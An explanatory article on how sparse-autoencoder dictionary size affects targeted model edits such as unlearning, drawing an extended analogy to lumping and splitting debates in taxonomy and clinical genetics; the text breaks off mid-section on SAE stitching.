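# Choosing the right granularity of learned features for targeted model edits

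## Sparse autoencoders, latents and what an ablation removes

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal activity of a larger one as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Researchers use SAEs to study what a language model represents and to edit the model. To make an edit, they pick the dictionary entries that seem to represent something unwanted, such as one author's biography or a dangerous piece of biology, and switch those entries off while the model runs. The edit can miss part of its target, and it can damage behavior it was not meant to change. How well it works depends a good deal on granularity, which is how finely the dictionary divides the model's activity compared with how broadly the editor has defined the target.

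### Activation vectors and overlapping directions

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. After each layer, the model has one list of numbers per token, called an activation vector. This vector has 768 entries in GPT-2 Small and 2,048 in Llama 3.2 1B. Later layers compute their outputs from these vectors alone, so changing a vector changes the model's behaviour without changing its weights.

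Single neurons, the individual entries of the vector, are often poor targets for an edit because they respond to several unrelated things. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes one in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Switching it off to stop the model from writing Korean would also affect how it handles citations.

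The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more properties than it has dimensions by giving each property its own direction in the vector space and letting the directions overlap. This works because most properties are absent most of the time. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), gives the smallest example, in which two properties share one number. The first property adds 1 and the second subtracts 1, so +1 means the first is present, −1 means the second is, and 0 means neither is. The scheme fails only when both are present, because they cancel to 0. If each occurs independently on one input in a hundred, both occur on one input in ten thousand.

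Overlap between directions causes what Shi and colleagues call interference. A reading along one direction also picks up a little of every overlapping property that is present. Likewise, an edit that subtracts something along one direction also changes the readings along all overlapping directions.

Superposition probably doesn't fully explain polysemantic neurons. Bricken and colleagues still found them in models trained so that only one neuron could fire at a time, which rules superposition out. The idea that each concept lies along a single direction is also a working assumption with known problems. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) mentions the names of weekdays, which GPT-2 seems to arrange in a cycle. Most work on targeted edits still starts from this assumption because it has proved useful.

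### What an SAE computes

Suppose the directions exist and nobody knows what they are. An SAE estimates them from a large sample of activation vectors. Given a vector $x$, its encoder computes one number for each entry in the dictionary:

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so most entries of $f(x)$ can be exactly zero. The decoder then rebuilds the vector as a weighted sum of learned directions $d_i$, plus a constant:

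$$\hat{x} = \sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i + b_{\text{dec}}$$

A latent is one unit of the SAE. It has an encoder row, which determines when it fires and how strongly, and a decoder direction, which it adds to the reconstruction. These are separate parameters, so two latents can add nearly the same direction while firing on different inputs.

Training adjusts all of them to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\,\lVert d_i \rVert$$

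averaged over the sample. The left-hand term is the reconstruction loss. The right-hand term is the sparsity penalty, and $\lambda$ sets how much accuracy the SAE gives up for a shorter description. This version of the penalty is the one that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) used in *Scaling Monosemanticity*. They included the length of $d_i$ because training could otherwise shrink every activation, lengthen every direction to match, and escape the penalty with the output unchanged. (From here on, directions have length 1, so that an activation is simply the size of what the latent adds.) Other designs control sparsity differently. A TopK SAE keeps the $k$ largest activations and sets the rest to zero, and a JumpReLU SAE learns a threshold for each latent.

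An SAE's dictionary size, or width, is the number of latents it has, and its L0 is the average number that fire on one input. The two can vary quite separately. Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs with about 1, 4 and 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic, and in all three fewer than 300 latents fired on an average token. Width can also overstate how many latents are in use. In the largest SAE, about 65% of the latents never fired over a sample of ten million tokens, which leaves roughly 12 million that did.

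The loss rewards accurate and short descriptions, but it contains no labels or other reference to the categories a person might want to edit. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for SAEs, describes the extreme case of an infinitely wide dictionary with an L0 of 1, which could reconstruct every vector perfectly by giving each its own latent, yet explain nothing. A good score on reconstruction and sparsity therefore does not guarantee that the latents are the right size for an edit.

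### Latents, features and concepts

Researchers often use "feature" both for the units of an SAE and for whatever the model represents. This is a bad habit in work on editing, because the interesting failures occur where the two differ. Here, a latent is a unit of an SAE. A feature is a property that the model represents, whether or not any latent captures it. A concept is a category that a person has named and wants to remove.

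Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, wanted to remove hazardous biological knowledge from two small Google models. That knowledge is the concept, and they measured it with WMDP-bio, a multiple-choice test on subjects such as bioterrorism and dual-use virology. One of the latents they found, number 9163 in an SAE on gemma-2b-it, fires on text about natural selection, mutation, fitness and adaptation. The feature behind it is harder to identify. The model may represent "selective pressure" as one property or as several, and we can't tell which from the latent's firing pattern alone.

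Training the same SAE twice is one way to test how far its latents drift from features. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (2026) trained SAEs with different random seeds on image models, paired their latents by direction, and removed each latent and its partner separately. A pair passed if the difference between the two resulting changes in the model's output was at most half the size of the first change. Across three settings, between 12% and 70% of pairs passed. If every latent were a faithful copy of a feature, nearly all of them should have. These SAEs learned from only 4,000 images, so the figures for language models may well be different. Still, "the latent for X" belongs to one dictionary, and another training run may not produce it.

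### Switching a latent off

An SAE never reconstructs the activation vector perfectly. Writing $\varepsilon(x)$ for what it leaves out, the full vector is

$$x = \sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i + b_{\text{dec}} + \varepsilon(x)$$

Zero ablation of latent $i$ sets $f_i(x)$ to zero and leaves every other term alone. The edited vector is therefore

$$x' = x - f_i(x)\,d_i$$

Ablating a latent subtracts its activation times its decoder direction at every token where the latent fires, and the later layers run on what remains. Ablating several latents subtracts the contribution of each.

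As a two-dimensional example, let $x = (3, 4)$, and let a latent with direction $(0.6, 0.8)$ fire at strength 2. Zero ablation subtracts the latent's contribution, $(1.2, 1.6)$, which leaves $(1.8, 2.4)$. This reduces the vector's component along the latent's direction from 5 to 3. The remaining 3 comes from other latents, the constant and the error term, which zero ablation does not change. Deleting the whole direction would be a more drastic edit that reduces the component to 0.

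The size of the subtraction is also a poor guide to its effect. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) gave Gemma-2-9B the words "In Turkey, people commonly speak", and it assigned "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. They then zero-ablated two latents, one at a time. One edit was four times as large as the other but barely changed the probability, while the smaller edit raised it to 0.403. Removing a latent that looks relevant can therefore make the answer more likely. Guo and colleagues chose this example afterwards as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

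#### Why the error stays in

Passing only the edited reconstruction to the later layers, without $\varepsilon(x)$, would be simpler, but it would remove everything the SAE failed to capture as well as the chosen latent. This extra loss would occur on every input, including those where the latent is inactive.

The second edit, dropping the SAE's error, can be the larger one. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) used SAEs whose errors accounted for 1–15% of the variance in the activations of a small model, Pythia-70M. Dropping the errors in the residual stream, the main vector that runs through the layers, severely disrupted the model. The SAEs of Templeton and colleagues explained at least 65% of the variance, which could leave up to 35% unexplained. Larger dictionaries may not solve this problem. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels,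 Smith and Tegmark (2024) found that larger SAEs mostly have high error in the same contexts as smaller ones, and that in the middle layers one part of the error stays roughly constant as the dictionary grows, if L0 is held fixed.

Adding the autoencoder's reconstruction error back to the decoder's output ensures that ablating a latent changes nothing where that latent is inactive. Some studies skip this step. In *Understanding Sparse Autoencoder Dictionary Size for Unlearning and Mechanistic Interpretability in LLMs*, Hatua, Cano and Subudhi (2026) feed the decoder's output to the rest of the model and compare the result with the unedited model. Some of the harm they record may therefore come from reconstruction error rather than from suppressing the latents.

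Keeping the error has a cost too. If part of the concept sits in $\varepsilon(x)$, no ablation of latents can reach it.

#### Other ways to turn a latent down

Common alternatives to setting the latent to zero give it a different value, which changes what the ablation subtracts from $x$.

| Edit | New activation of the latent | Subtracted from $x$ |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | $0$ | $f_i\,d_i$ |
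| Mean ablation | $r$, an average over reference data | $(f_i - r)\,d_i$ |
| Partial suppression | $w f_i$, with $w$ between 0 and 1 | $(1 - w)\,f_i\,d_i$ |
| Negative clamping | $-c$, only where $f_i > 0$ | $(f_i + c)\,d_i$ |

Mean ablation replaces a latent's activation with its average over the reference data, $r$, so it removes only what is specific to the current input. That suits Marks and colleagues, who study how a model handles one grammatical task, but it works less well for removing a concept. If the concept is common in the reference texts, the edit leaves the latent at its average activation, even on inputs where it was inactive before. For a latent that rarely fires in the reference data, $r$ is close to zero, so using the mean instead of zero makes little difference.

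Partial suppression lets an edit apply the largest reductions to the latents that seem most specific to the target. Hatua and colleagues rank latents by how much more strongly they activate on texts about the author to be forgotten than on texts about other authors, and select the top 50 to 500. The weights run from about 0.02 for the top latent to exactly 1 for the last one selected, which the edit leaves unchanged. An edit of "500 latents" in this scheme may therefore leave many of them close to full strength.

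Negative clamping sets a latent to a negative value instead of zero. Farrell and colleagues adopted it because zero ablation had so little effect. They tested latent 9163 on a question about antibiotic resistance in bats, which the model answered correctly with a probability above 0.99. Setting the latent to zero made no noticeable difference. At values around −10 to −15 the probability began to fall, and by about −20 the model gave a wrong answer, option C, with the same confidence as it had given the right one. The latent's highest natural activation on the WMDP-bio texts was 10.88, so the clamp value was about twice as large, with the opposite sign.

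It is unclear whether clamping latents removes knowledge. Farrell and colleagues tested this by clamping randomly chosen latents whenever the originally selected ones activated. The edit became much less effective in one model but worked just as well in the other. This suggests that in the second model the selected latents served to detect the subject, and that a large change to the model's activations in almost any direction was then enough to produce the effect.

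Zero ablation is more informative about granularity than clamping. Karvonen and colleagues point out that pushing on a few important latents can change behaviour even when the concept is spread over many others. Zeroing removes the concept's influence only if the selected latents carry all of it. Li notes that zero ablation also "has no strength to tune", so two such edits differ only in the latents chosen. A developer who just wants the model to stop answering may reasonably prefer clamping, but its success is weak evidence that the selected latents are the right ones.

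### Completeness and isolation

Two measures of an edit's success are completeness, the degree to which it removes the whole concept, and isolation, the degree to which it leaves everything else unchanged. Both terms come from Karvonen and colleagues, who test whether a small set of latents captures a concept fully and whether different concepts occupy distinct sets of latents. ("Completeness" has a different meaning in work on circuits.) Measuring completeness and isolation requires a forget set, the examples on which the edit should change the model's behavior, and a retain set, the examples on which it should not.

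If an edit changes the model as intended on 80 of the 100 examples in the forget set and disturbs 5 of the 1,000 in the retain set, its completeness is 80% and its isolation is 99.5%.

The edit looks more careful on these sets than it would be in use, because they do not contain targets and other inputs in their natural proportion. If the concept turns up in one input per thousand, then a million inputs contain 1,000 targets and 999,000 others. At the same rates, the edit removes 800 targets and disturbs about 5,000 other inputs, or about six for every target removed. It also matters which targets the edit misses. Twenty misses that all concern one subtopic are worse than twenty scattered at random, because they mean that the subtopic has survived intact.

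In practice, edits trade forgetting the target knowledge against preserving other knowledge. Khoriaty, Shportko and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning*, clamped five latents in the model gemma-2-2b to −300. Accuracy on WMDP-bio fell from 58.6% to 29.9%, where guessing would give 25%, and accuracy on their retain questions fell from 57.1% to 55.2%. A second method used ten latents only as a detector and clamped a different latent associated with refusals. It lowered WMDP-bio accuracy further, to 27.2%, but also reduced retain accuracy to 53.5%. The retain questions covered history, geography, computer science and human aging. All but the last are far from biology, so the scores don't measure the effect on ordinary microbiology, which this kind of edit would probably damage first.

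### One latent, twenty, or part of another

Leask and colleagues give a toy example of how dictionary size can affect which latents an SAE learns. A model represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE might learn six latents, one for each colour and each shape, and describe a blue square with two of them. A larger SAE might learn nine, one for each combination, and describe the blue square with one. The sparsity penalty favours the nine-latent solution because fewer latents fire.

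Removing "blue" takes one subtraction in the small dictionary, and every object keeps its shape. The large dictionary has no latent for blue. Ablating "blue square", "blue circle" and "blue triangle" removes the colour from every object, but it also removes the shape of each blue object. This edit has perfect completeness but poor isolation, even though the underlying model is the same.

Both situations occur in real dictionaries. If one latent matches the concept, zeroing it is enough. If a larger dictionary has divided the concept among twenty latents (feature splitting), the editor has to find all twenty. When they cover equal shares of the cases, ablating sixteen gives the 80 out of 100 above. A latent for something else can also carry the concept, as when the latent for the word "short" also carries "starts with S" (feature absorption). Zeroing that latent damages the word, but the concept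 remains if the latent is left alone, so the editor needs to subtract part of a direction or use a different dictionary.

Researchers have to decide which cases a concept covers before they can count the latents that belong to it. Even for "starts with S", they have to decide whether a lower-case s counts.

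## Deciding what the concept includes: lumping and splitting in taxonomy

Whether a lower-case s counts as "starts with S" is a question about how much variation one name should cover. Biologists have argued over the same kind of question for nearly two centuries in taxonomy, the sorting of organisms into named groups. Conservationists and doctors act on some of the taxonomists' decisions, so there is a record of where the boundaries helped or hindered an intervention.

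### What lumpers and splitters want

Lumpers prefer a few broad groups and tolerate variation inside them, while splitters prefer many narrow groups and name small differences separately. People often credit the terms to Charles Darwin, who wrote to the botanist Joseph Hooker on 1 August 1857 that "It is good to have hair-splitters & lumpers". Darwin was counting the varieties that botanists had recorded in large and small genera, and such a count depends heavily on which botanist defined the groups.

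In *Whence Lumpers and Splitters?*, Glenn Branch of the National Center for Science Education finds the naturalist Edward Newman using the terms "lumpers" and "splitters" together in 1845. Branch also quotes an 1855 letter to Darwin from the botanist Hewett Watson, who estimated that a botanist of Hooker's school would recognise 60,000 species of vascular plants or fewer, while one who followed Alexis Jordan would recognise 300,000 among the same plants.

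In 1945 the palaeontologist George Gaylord Simpson recorded the jokes that critics made about splitters and lumpers. Critics said that splitters put two animals in different genera if they could tell them apart, and in different species if they couldn't. They said that lumpers called any carnivore a cat if it was neither a dog nor a bear.

Both sides have reasonable worries. Lumpers don't want to multiply names for trivial differences, while splitters, as UC San Diego (2006) explains in notes on human fossils, don't want to overlook variation that could turn out to matter. Conchologists of America's *Lumping and splitting* adds a practical argument for splitting, because merging groups that were divided too finely is much easier than separating groups that were wrongly merged. This is true of a database of shells, where either mistake can wait for a correction, but it is less reassuring when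 people act on the boundary before it is corrected.

(How finely to divide is a separate question from what to divide by. Pheneticists group organisms by overall resemblance and cladists by common descent, and either method leaves room for lumpers and splitters.)

### The tuatara: two species, then one

The tuatara, a lizard-like reptile that survives on small islands off New Zealand, is the only living member of a once widespread order. New Zealand has protected it by law since 1895 under a single species name. In 1990, Charles Daugherty and colleagues argued that using a single name had done harm, in a paper that *Nature* ran under the headline "Bad Taxonomy Can Kill".

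Daugherty and colleagues compared tuatara bodies and allozymes, which are variant forms of the same protein. The tuatara of North Brother Island, which live in 1.7 hectares of scrub, differed from the rest on both measures. The researchers therefore revived a second species, *Sphenodon guntheri*, which Walter Buller had named in 1877. They argued that officials who believed there was only one kind of tuatara had seen no need to intervene on particular islands, and that this had contributed to the loss of 10 of the 40 populations in a century.

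The biologist Greg Mayer (2011) recalls being bothered by reasoning that seemed to make any two populations separate species once someone could tell them apart. In his view, species should not be defined by an arbitrary amount of difference.

In 2010 Jennifer Hay, Daugherty and others re-examined tuatara classification using two kinds of DNA marker and a better analysis of the original protein data. Hilary Miller, who studies tuatara genetics, explained the result in the NZ Herald. Mitochondrial DNA showed that North Brother tuatara were close to those on the other Cook Strait islands, and that the main division was between Cook Strait and the islands further north. The reanalysed protein data showed the same main division. If the North Brother tuatara deserved to be a separate species, so did the northern tuatara. Hay and colleagues preferred a single species with three distinct groups.

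This changed little on the islands, because the Department of Conservation was already managing the three groups separately. *The tuatara genome reveals ancient features of amniote evolution* (2020), which drew on much more DNA, also supports a single species and also recommends that managers keep treating North Brother as an independent unit. At more than two-thirds of the variable sites in the genome, one variant occurred on only one of the three islands sampled.

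The 1990 paper's concern about neglected populations was justified, though its species classification was probably wrong. Managers could protect each island's variants under one species name or three. It is harder to say how much the single name contributed to the earlier losses, since introduced pests and shrinking habitat were also killing tuatara.

Miller also sees a risk in strict separation. North Brother's tuatara are badly inbred, and they may differ from other tuatara partly because they lost variation by chance when the population was tiny. If so, keeping them separate preserves that damage along with the diversity, and bringing in a few animals from neighbouring islands might help. Miller raises this as a question and doesn't recommend it.

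### The Florida panther: crossing a named line

Wildlife managers in Florida had already made a cross of this kind. The Florida panther is a population of pumas with its own subspecies name, *Puma concolor coryi*. By the early 1990s, only about 20 to 25 adults remained. More than 80% of the males born between 1990 and 1992 had at least one undescended testicle, many animals had heart defects, and the modeled chance of extinction within two decades was 95%. *Genetic Restoration of the Florida Panther* (Johnson, 2010) reports that in 1995 managers released eight female pumas from Texas into the population. These belonged to a different named subspecies, *P. c. stanleyana*.

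Anyone whose goal was to preserve the subspecies had reason to object, because the release would dilute it. Milius, in *Science News*, reports that the plan was "highly discussed". Its supporters pointed out that pumas had once exchanged genes between Texas and Florida, so the cross would restore a link that existed before the Florida population became isolated.

Five of the eight females bred. About 52% of kittens in the more mixed groups survived their first year, compared with 24% of kittens with pure or nearly pure Florida ancestry. The number of panthers tripled. New highway underpasses and more than 120,000 hectares of protected habitat probably contributed to the increase, along with the crossbreeding.

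Whether the release succeeded also depends on where one draws the boundary. Of the 29 purebred Florida panthers alive in 2002, 23 were gone by 2004, and by 2010 field workers had seen no purebred kittens for several years. The release sped up the disappearance of unmixed *coryi*, so it failed if the goal was to preserve them, but it succeeded if the goal was to have healthy pumas in Florida that still carried local genes.

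In *Genetic rescue of Florida panthers reduced homozygosity but did not swamp ancestral genotypes*, Aguilar-Gómez, Yuan and colleagues (2025) checked that second standard by sequencing 29 panthers sampled after the release. All had mixed ancestry, 24% to 61% of it from Texas, although the original plan had aimed for about 20%. Yet they found no part of the genome where Texas ancestry had replaced Florida ancestry in every animal. The panthers carried about as many harmful variants as before, but they less often had two copies of the same one, which is when many such variants cause harm. The benefit may not last, because in simulations where the population stayed small, fitness dropped again within 20 generations.

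### Can a narrow boundary prevent a rescue?

Because of problems like these, Frankham, Ballou and colleagues (2012) conclude in *Implications of different species concepts for conserving biodiversity* that the diagnostic phylogenetic concept is unsuitable for conservation. This concept, one of about 26 definitions of a species, roughly counts any group as a species if its members share a trait that distinguishes them from all other groups. Small isolated populations easily meet this definition because each loses different genetic variants by chance. They are also the populations most likely to need mates from outside. If each counts as a species, bringing in those mates means crossing species, which regulations might forbid.

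Species can also be defined too broadly. The chapter *Is the taxonomy appropriate?* warns that this can lead managers to cross populations whose offspring then do worse, an effect called outbreeding depression. It recommends defining species by reproductive isolation, which tracks that risk more directly than visible differences do.

Other biologists doubt that the definition matters so much. In an earlier review, *Implications of changing species definitions for conservation purposes*, Garnett and Christidis found that most threatened-species laws and conventions avoid arguments over definitions. They were arguing against the claim that conservation needs narrower species definitions, but their finding also weakens the fear that narrower definitions would restrict managers. Coyne and Mayer go further in *Carl Zimmer on species and conservation* (2024), arguing that people can conserve biological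 diversity whatever their species concept, and that insisting on conserving species leaves them with dozens of concepts that each lead to a different decision.

The tuatara case supports these critics, because managers kept three groups apart under one species name. The panther case supports them less clearly, because the named line that managers crossed separated subspecies, and Frankham and colleagues worry about lines between species. The dispute seems to depend on how automatically a rule follows from a name. A poor boundary does limited harm when officials can make exceptions, but when the rule applies to everything inside the boundary, the boundary determines the outcome.

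### How ClinGen decides what counts as one disease

Medical geneticists have gone further than conservationists in writing down their boundary decisions. ClinGen, a consortium established by the US National Institutes of Health, grades the evidence that a gene causes a particular disease, so it must first define the disease. About 30% of the genes linked to single-gene diseases are listed with two or more conditions, according to *Generating Clinical-Grade Gene–Disease Validity Classifications Through the ClinGen Data Platforms*. These may be separate diseases, or one disease that looks different in different people.

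*Lumping versus splitting* (Thaxton, Goldstein and colleagues, 2022) treats the conditions as one disease unless there are clear reasons to split them. A curator then works through four questions.

1. **Assertion.** Have experts or the standard catalogues already tied the gene to more than one disease? If not, the curator normally keeps a single disease.
2. **Molecular mechanism.** Do the conditions arise in different ways, for example one from variants that disable the protein and another from variants that make it overactive? If nobody knows, that is a strong reason to lump.
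3. **Phenotypic variability.** Do symptoms differ more between families than within a family whose members share the same variant? If relatives differ as much as strangers do, one variable disease is the likelier explanation.
4. **Inheritance pattern.** Does one condition require two faulty copies of the gene and another only one, and do the two then call for different care? If the two-copy form is just a more severe version, the curator lumps them.

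The curator weighs the answers together and consults experts if they balance.

Thaxton and colleagues split the conditions linked to the gene *FH*, which encodes the enzyme fumarase. Children with two faulty copies have fumarase deficiency, a severe disorder that affects the brain from infancy. Adults with one faulty copy are prone to benign muscle tumours and kidney cancer. They based this decision on assertion, variability and inheritance, without a difference in molecular mechanism. For the gene *SLC26A4*, they merged an inherited form of deafness with Pendred syndrome, in which deafness often comes with thyroid disease.

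The default favours lumping because evidence on rare diseases is scarce and splitting divides it. ClinGen calls a link between a gene and a disease "limited" if it scores up to 6 points, "moderate" from 7 to 11, and "strong" from 12 to 18. If a panel splits a syndrome with 12 points of evidence into three symptoms with 4 points each, one strong link becomes three limited ones. Under American professional guidance, disease-focused genetic tests should include only genes with at least a moderate link, so this gene would drop off the test and doctors could miss the diagnosis. Thaxton and colleagues found lowered grades of this kind for two genes, *MEN1* and *CRYAB*.

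Some expert groups had split too much because they followed the genetic tests already on the market, which laboratories organise by symptom. Under the current guidelines, a gene's presence on a test for one symptom is not enough reason for a split. Panels that follow the guidelines split sparingly. In *Expert Panel Curation of 31 Genes in Relation to Limb Girdle Muscular Dystrophy*, the panel split four genes into separate diseases, all by inheritance pattern, and kept a single disease for each of the rest.

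A taxonomy can keep a broad category after splitting it. Under the rules in Mondo's *ClinGen lumping splitting*, the Mondo disease catalogue keeps the old term and lists the new diseases beneath it.

### Can the mechanism settle the boundary?

ClinGen treats mechanism as one consideration among four. The philosopher Carl Craver argued in *Mechanisms and Natural Kinds* (2009) that even a full account of the mechanism would not make other considerations unnecessary. Craver examines the rule that a category should be split if different mechanisms produce its members, and two categories merged if the same mechanism produces both. Applying this rule requires deciding what counts as the same mechanism. Two mechanisms can match in outline and differ in detail, and the mechanisms themselves don't determine how much detail matters. Where one mechanism ends and another begins also depends partly on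 what someone wants to explain.

*FH* is a convenient example, although it isn't Craver's. The two diseases share one mechanism if it is described as "fumarase fails", but have two different mechanisms if the description includes the number of faulty copies and the tissue where the trouble starts. Both descriptions are accurate. Mechanisms rule out many bad boundaries, but people have to choose among the rest according to their purpose.

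Stephen Yablo's *Mental Causation* (1992) offers a way to match a concept's boundary to a purpose. In its example, a pigeon that has learned to peck only at red things pecks at a scarlet triangle. The triangle's being scarlet is enough to cause the peck but isn't required, because the pigeon would also peck at a crimson one. Its being coloured is required but isn't enough, because the pigeon ignores blue. "Red" includes everything that makes the pigeon peck and nothing that doesn't, and Yablo calls such a cause proportional to its effect.

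James Woodward, in *Causation in Biology* (2010), restates proportionality in terms of interventions. A well-chosen description of a cause conveys which changes to it would change the effect, and leaves out distinctions that would make no difference. Woodward distinguishes proportionality from specificity, which has two common meanings. The first is fine control. A radio's tuning dial has it because each of its many settings brings in something different, whereas the power switch only turns the sound on or off. The second is that a cause has few effects besides the one in question.

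Zero ablation resembles the power switch, so it cannot offer specificity in the sense of fine control. The other sense of specificity is close to what an editor means by isolation. Proportionality applies earlier, when the editor defines the target. If an editor wants the pigeon to stop pecking at red, removing only "scarlet" leaves it pecking at crimson, while removing "coloured" also takes away its ability to tell blue from green.

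Proportionality depends on the alternatives one compares, which is a known weakness. If the trainer only shows scarlet and blue, "scarlet" predicts the pecking as well as "red" does. Laura Franklin-Hall raised an objection of this kind against Woodward in 2016. This is a practical problem for an editor, who will accept a boundary that is too narrow if the test set has no crimson, or too wide if it has no blue.

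### Testing the rule on real cases

Put simply, proportionality tells an editor to make the category as broad as the effect and no broader. Applied to the biological cases, the rule gives these answers:

| Case | Effect that someone wants | Boundary that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Tuatara | Keep the variants found on particular islands | Each genetic group separately |
| Tuatara | Reduce inbreeding on North Brother | Possibly all of Cook Strait |
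| Panther | Keep healthy pumas in Florida | Florida and Texas pumas together |
| Panther | Keep an unmixed lineage | The Florida subspecies alone |
| *FH* | Tell a patient what to expect | Two diseases |
| *FH* | Find people who carry a faulty copy | One gene |

The rule gives a usable answer in every row, but it gives two for each case, depending on which effect people want. It doesn't determine which effect they should want. Most of the dispute over the panther was about that choice, so a better definition of a subspecies would not have ended it.

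Applying the rule also requires facts that may not be known when the decision is made. In 1995 nobody knew whether Texas and Florida pumas differed in ways that mattered for survival in a swamp. Managers had to guess that grouping the two populations together was not too broad, and the relevant genomes were not available until three decades later. Someone editing a model can check a guess much sooner, because an ablation is reversible and takes minutes to test.

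### Writing the specification for an edit

None of these biologists, geneticists or philosophers was writing about latents, so applying their experience to latents is an argument by analogy. The analogy is imperfect because organisms, unlike latents, have ancestors and offspring. A second training run may also produce a different set of latents, whereas reclassifying the tuatara doesn't change the animals. But in both cases, someone has to act on a boundary that the evidence constrains but doesn't fully determine. A poor boundary does the most harm when nobody makes exceptions to it, and an ablation follows its boundary automatically, with no wildlife manager to make them.

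That is a good reason to write the boundary down before starting. Suppose a company agrees to remove a living novelist's private biography from a model. A specification might look like this:

| Part | Examples | Cost of an error |
|---|---|---|
| Cases to remove | Her birth date, address, family and health, whether the question uses her name, a nickname or "the author of" a certain novel | A private fact stays available |
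| Close neighbours to keep | Other people with her surname, other novelists from her town, birth dates in general | The model gets worse at ordinary questions |
| Disputed cases | The plots of her novels, a prize she won, her appearance in her brother's biography | Depends on the case |

Questions that check whether an edit preserved other knowledge should cover topics close to the one removed, because the edit is most likely to damage those. If the edit removes facts about a novelist, for example, the test should include questions about another novelist from the same town. The questions about the removed facts should also vary. If they all contain the novelist's full name, an edit can pass by suppressing the name while leaving the facts available to anyone who identifies the novelist by the title of a novel.

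Disputed cases call for a decision, and the costs can guide it. Let $p$ be the share of reviewers who think that a case belongs to the concept, $c_{\text{miss}}$ the cost of leaving it in the model if they are right, and $c_{\text{over}}$ the cost of removing it if they are wrong. Treating $p$ as a rough probability, removal has the lower expected cost when

$$p > \frac{c_{\text{over}}}{c_{\text{miss}} + c_{\text{over}}}$$

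If exposing the brother's address would be nine times as bad as losing it needlessly, the threshold for removal is 10%, so the company should remove it even when only 11% of reviewers think it belongs. If losing the plot of a famous novel would be three times as bad as leaving it in, the threshold is 75%. These numbers are guesses, but writing them down shows which guess a decision depends on. It also accounts for differences in harm between cases, which a single percentage for the whole edit would hide.

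ClinGen's default also suits an edit. The company can start with one broad concept, "private biography", and split it only where it wants different treatment, as it might for facts the novelist has published herself. It can also add a subtopic label to each test case, much as Mondo files narrow diseases under a broad one. The company can then easily combine the subtopics into one score and still see if one of them, such as her health, has survived the edit.

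The editor should also write the specification before anyone searches the dictionary. Some of ClinGen's experts based their boundaries on existing tests, and an editor who looks at the latents first can easily do the same. A latent that fires neatly on literary prizes doesn't justify drawing the concept's boundary there, even though it makes "literary prizes" look like a natural part of the concept. Similarly, a gene's inclusion in a commercial test doesn't justify naming a new disease.

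The company may later learn something that changes its mind, as Daugherty and Hay did, and it can then record the new boundary and the reason for it in a dated revision. The reason should concern what people need the edit to do. If no set of latents separates the novelist's life from the plots of her novels, the edit has failed to meet the boundary, which stays the same.

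## Comparing dictionaries of different sizes: splits, new latents and composites

Once the specification is written, an editor can search a dictionary for latents that match it. The results depend on the dictionary's size. A latent from a small dictionary may reappear almost unchanged in a larger one, split into several narrower latents, or merge with another latent. The larger dictionary may also have latents for things the smaller one missed. These cases call for different ablations, so the editor needs a way to tell them apart.

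### Base64 strings and chemical elements

The best-known example of feature splitting comes from a one-layer language model. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs of several sizes on it and looked for latents that fire on base64, a way of writing binary data as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. The dictionary with 512 latents had one such latent, which seemed to fire on every token of a base64 string. The dictionary with 4,096 latents had three, and the one with 16,384 had many more.

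The smallest dictionary has a single base64 latent, and the next dictionary up has three that together seem to cover the same inputs. Two of the three were easy to interpret, because one fires mostly on letters and the other mostly on digits. The third was hard to interpret until the researchers noticed that it responds strongly to the token "ICAgICAg", which decodes to six spaces. It fires on base64 strings that encode ordinary text. Someone who wanted to remove base64 could zero one latent in the smallest dictionary, but would have to find all three in the larger one, including the one that is hard to recognise.

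Narrower latents can also differ in their effects on the output. The digit latent promotes another digit much less than the letter latent does, probably because the tokenizer would have merged two consecutive digits into one token. A broad latent for the word "the" in mathematical writing promotes general continuations such as "denominator" and "remainder", while a narrower one for machine learning promotes "dataset" and "classifier".

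Bricken and colleagues found that latents for technical writing both split and merge from one dictionary to the next larger one, so a broad latent does not always divide into its own set of narrow ones. They still conjectured that an unlimited dictionary would converge on some ideal set of "true features", and that a small dictionary summarizes that set. If so, choosing the wrong size would mainly lose some detail.

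A smaller dictionary may not simply summarize a larger one, because it can miss some features entirely. Leask and colleagues point out that Templeton and colleagues found latents for individual chemical elements in a larger SAE that had no counterpart in a smaller one. An editor can at least switch off a broad latent. But if the small dictionary doesn't represent an element at all, the information about it sits in the reconstruction error, which zero ablation leaves in place. The editor then needs a larger dictionary or a different method.

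### Stitching one SAE into another

Leask and colleagues developed SAE stitching to separate the two cases. They trained eight SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2 Small, doubling the dictionary size each time from 768 latents to 98,304. The average squared reconstruction error fell from 2.72 to 1.14 across this range, while L0 stayed between about 35 and 44. They also used two public SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, with 16,384 and 32,768 latents.

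The method starts by taking one latent $j$ from the larger SAE and adding its contribution to the smaller SAE's reconstruction:

$$\hat{x}_{\text{stitched}} = \hat{x}_{\text{small}} + f_j(x)\,d_j$$

(The full method also blends the constants of the two decoders, but these are so similar that blending them makes almost no difference.) If the average error falls, the latent has added information that the smaller SAE lacked. If the error rises, the smaller SAE already represented that information, and the stitched version counts it twice. Suppose a vector has a component of 5 along some direction and the smaller SAE reconstructs 4.5 of it. A latent that adds another 4.5 brings the total to 9, so the squared error along that direction rises from 0.25 to 16.

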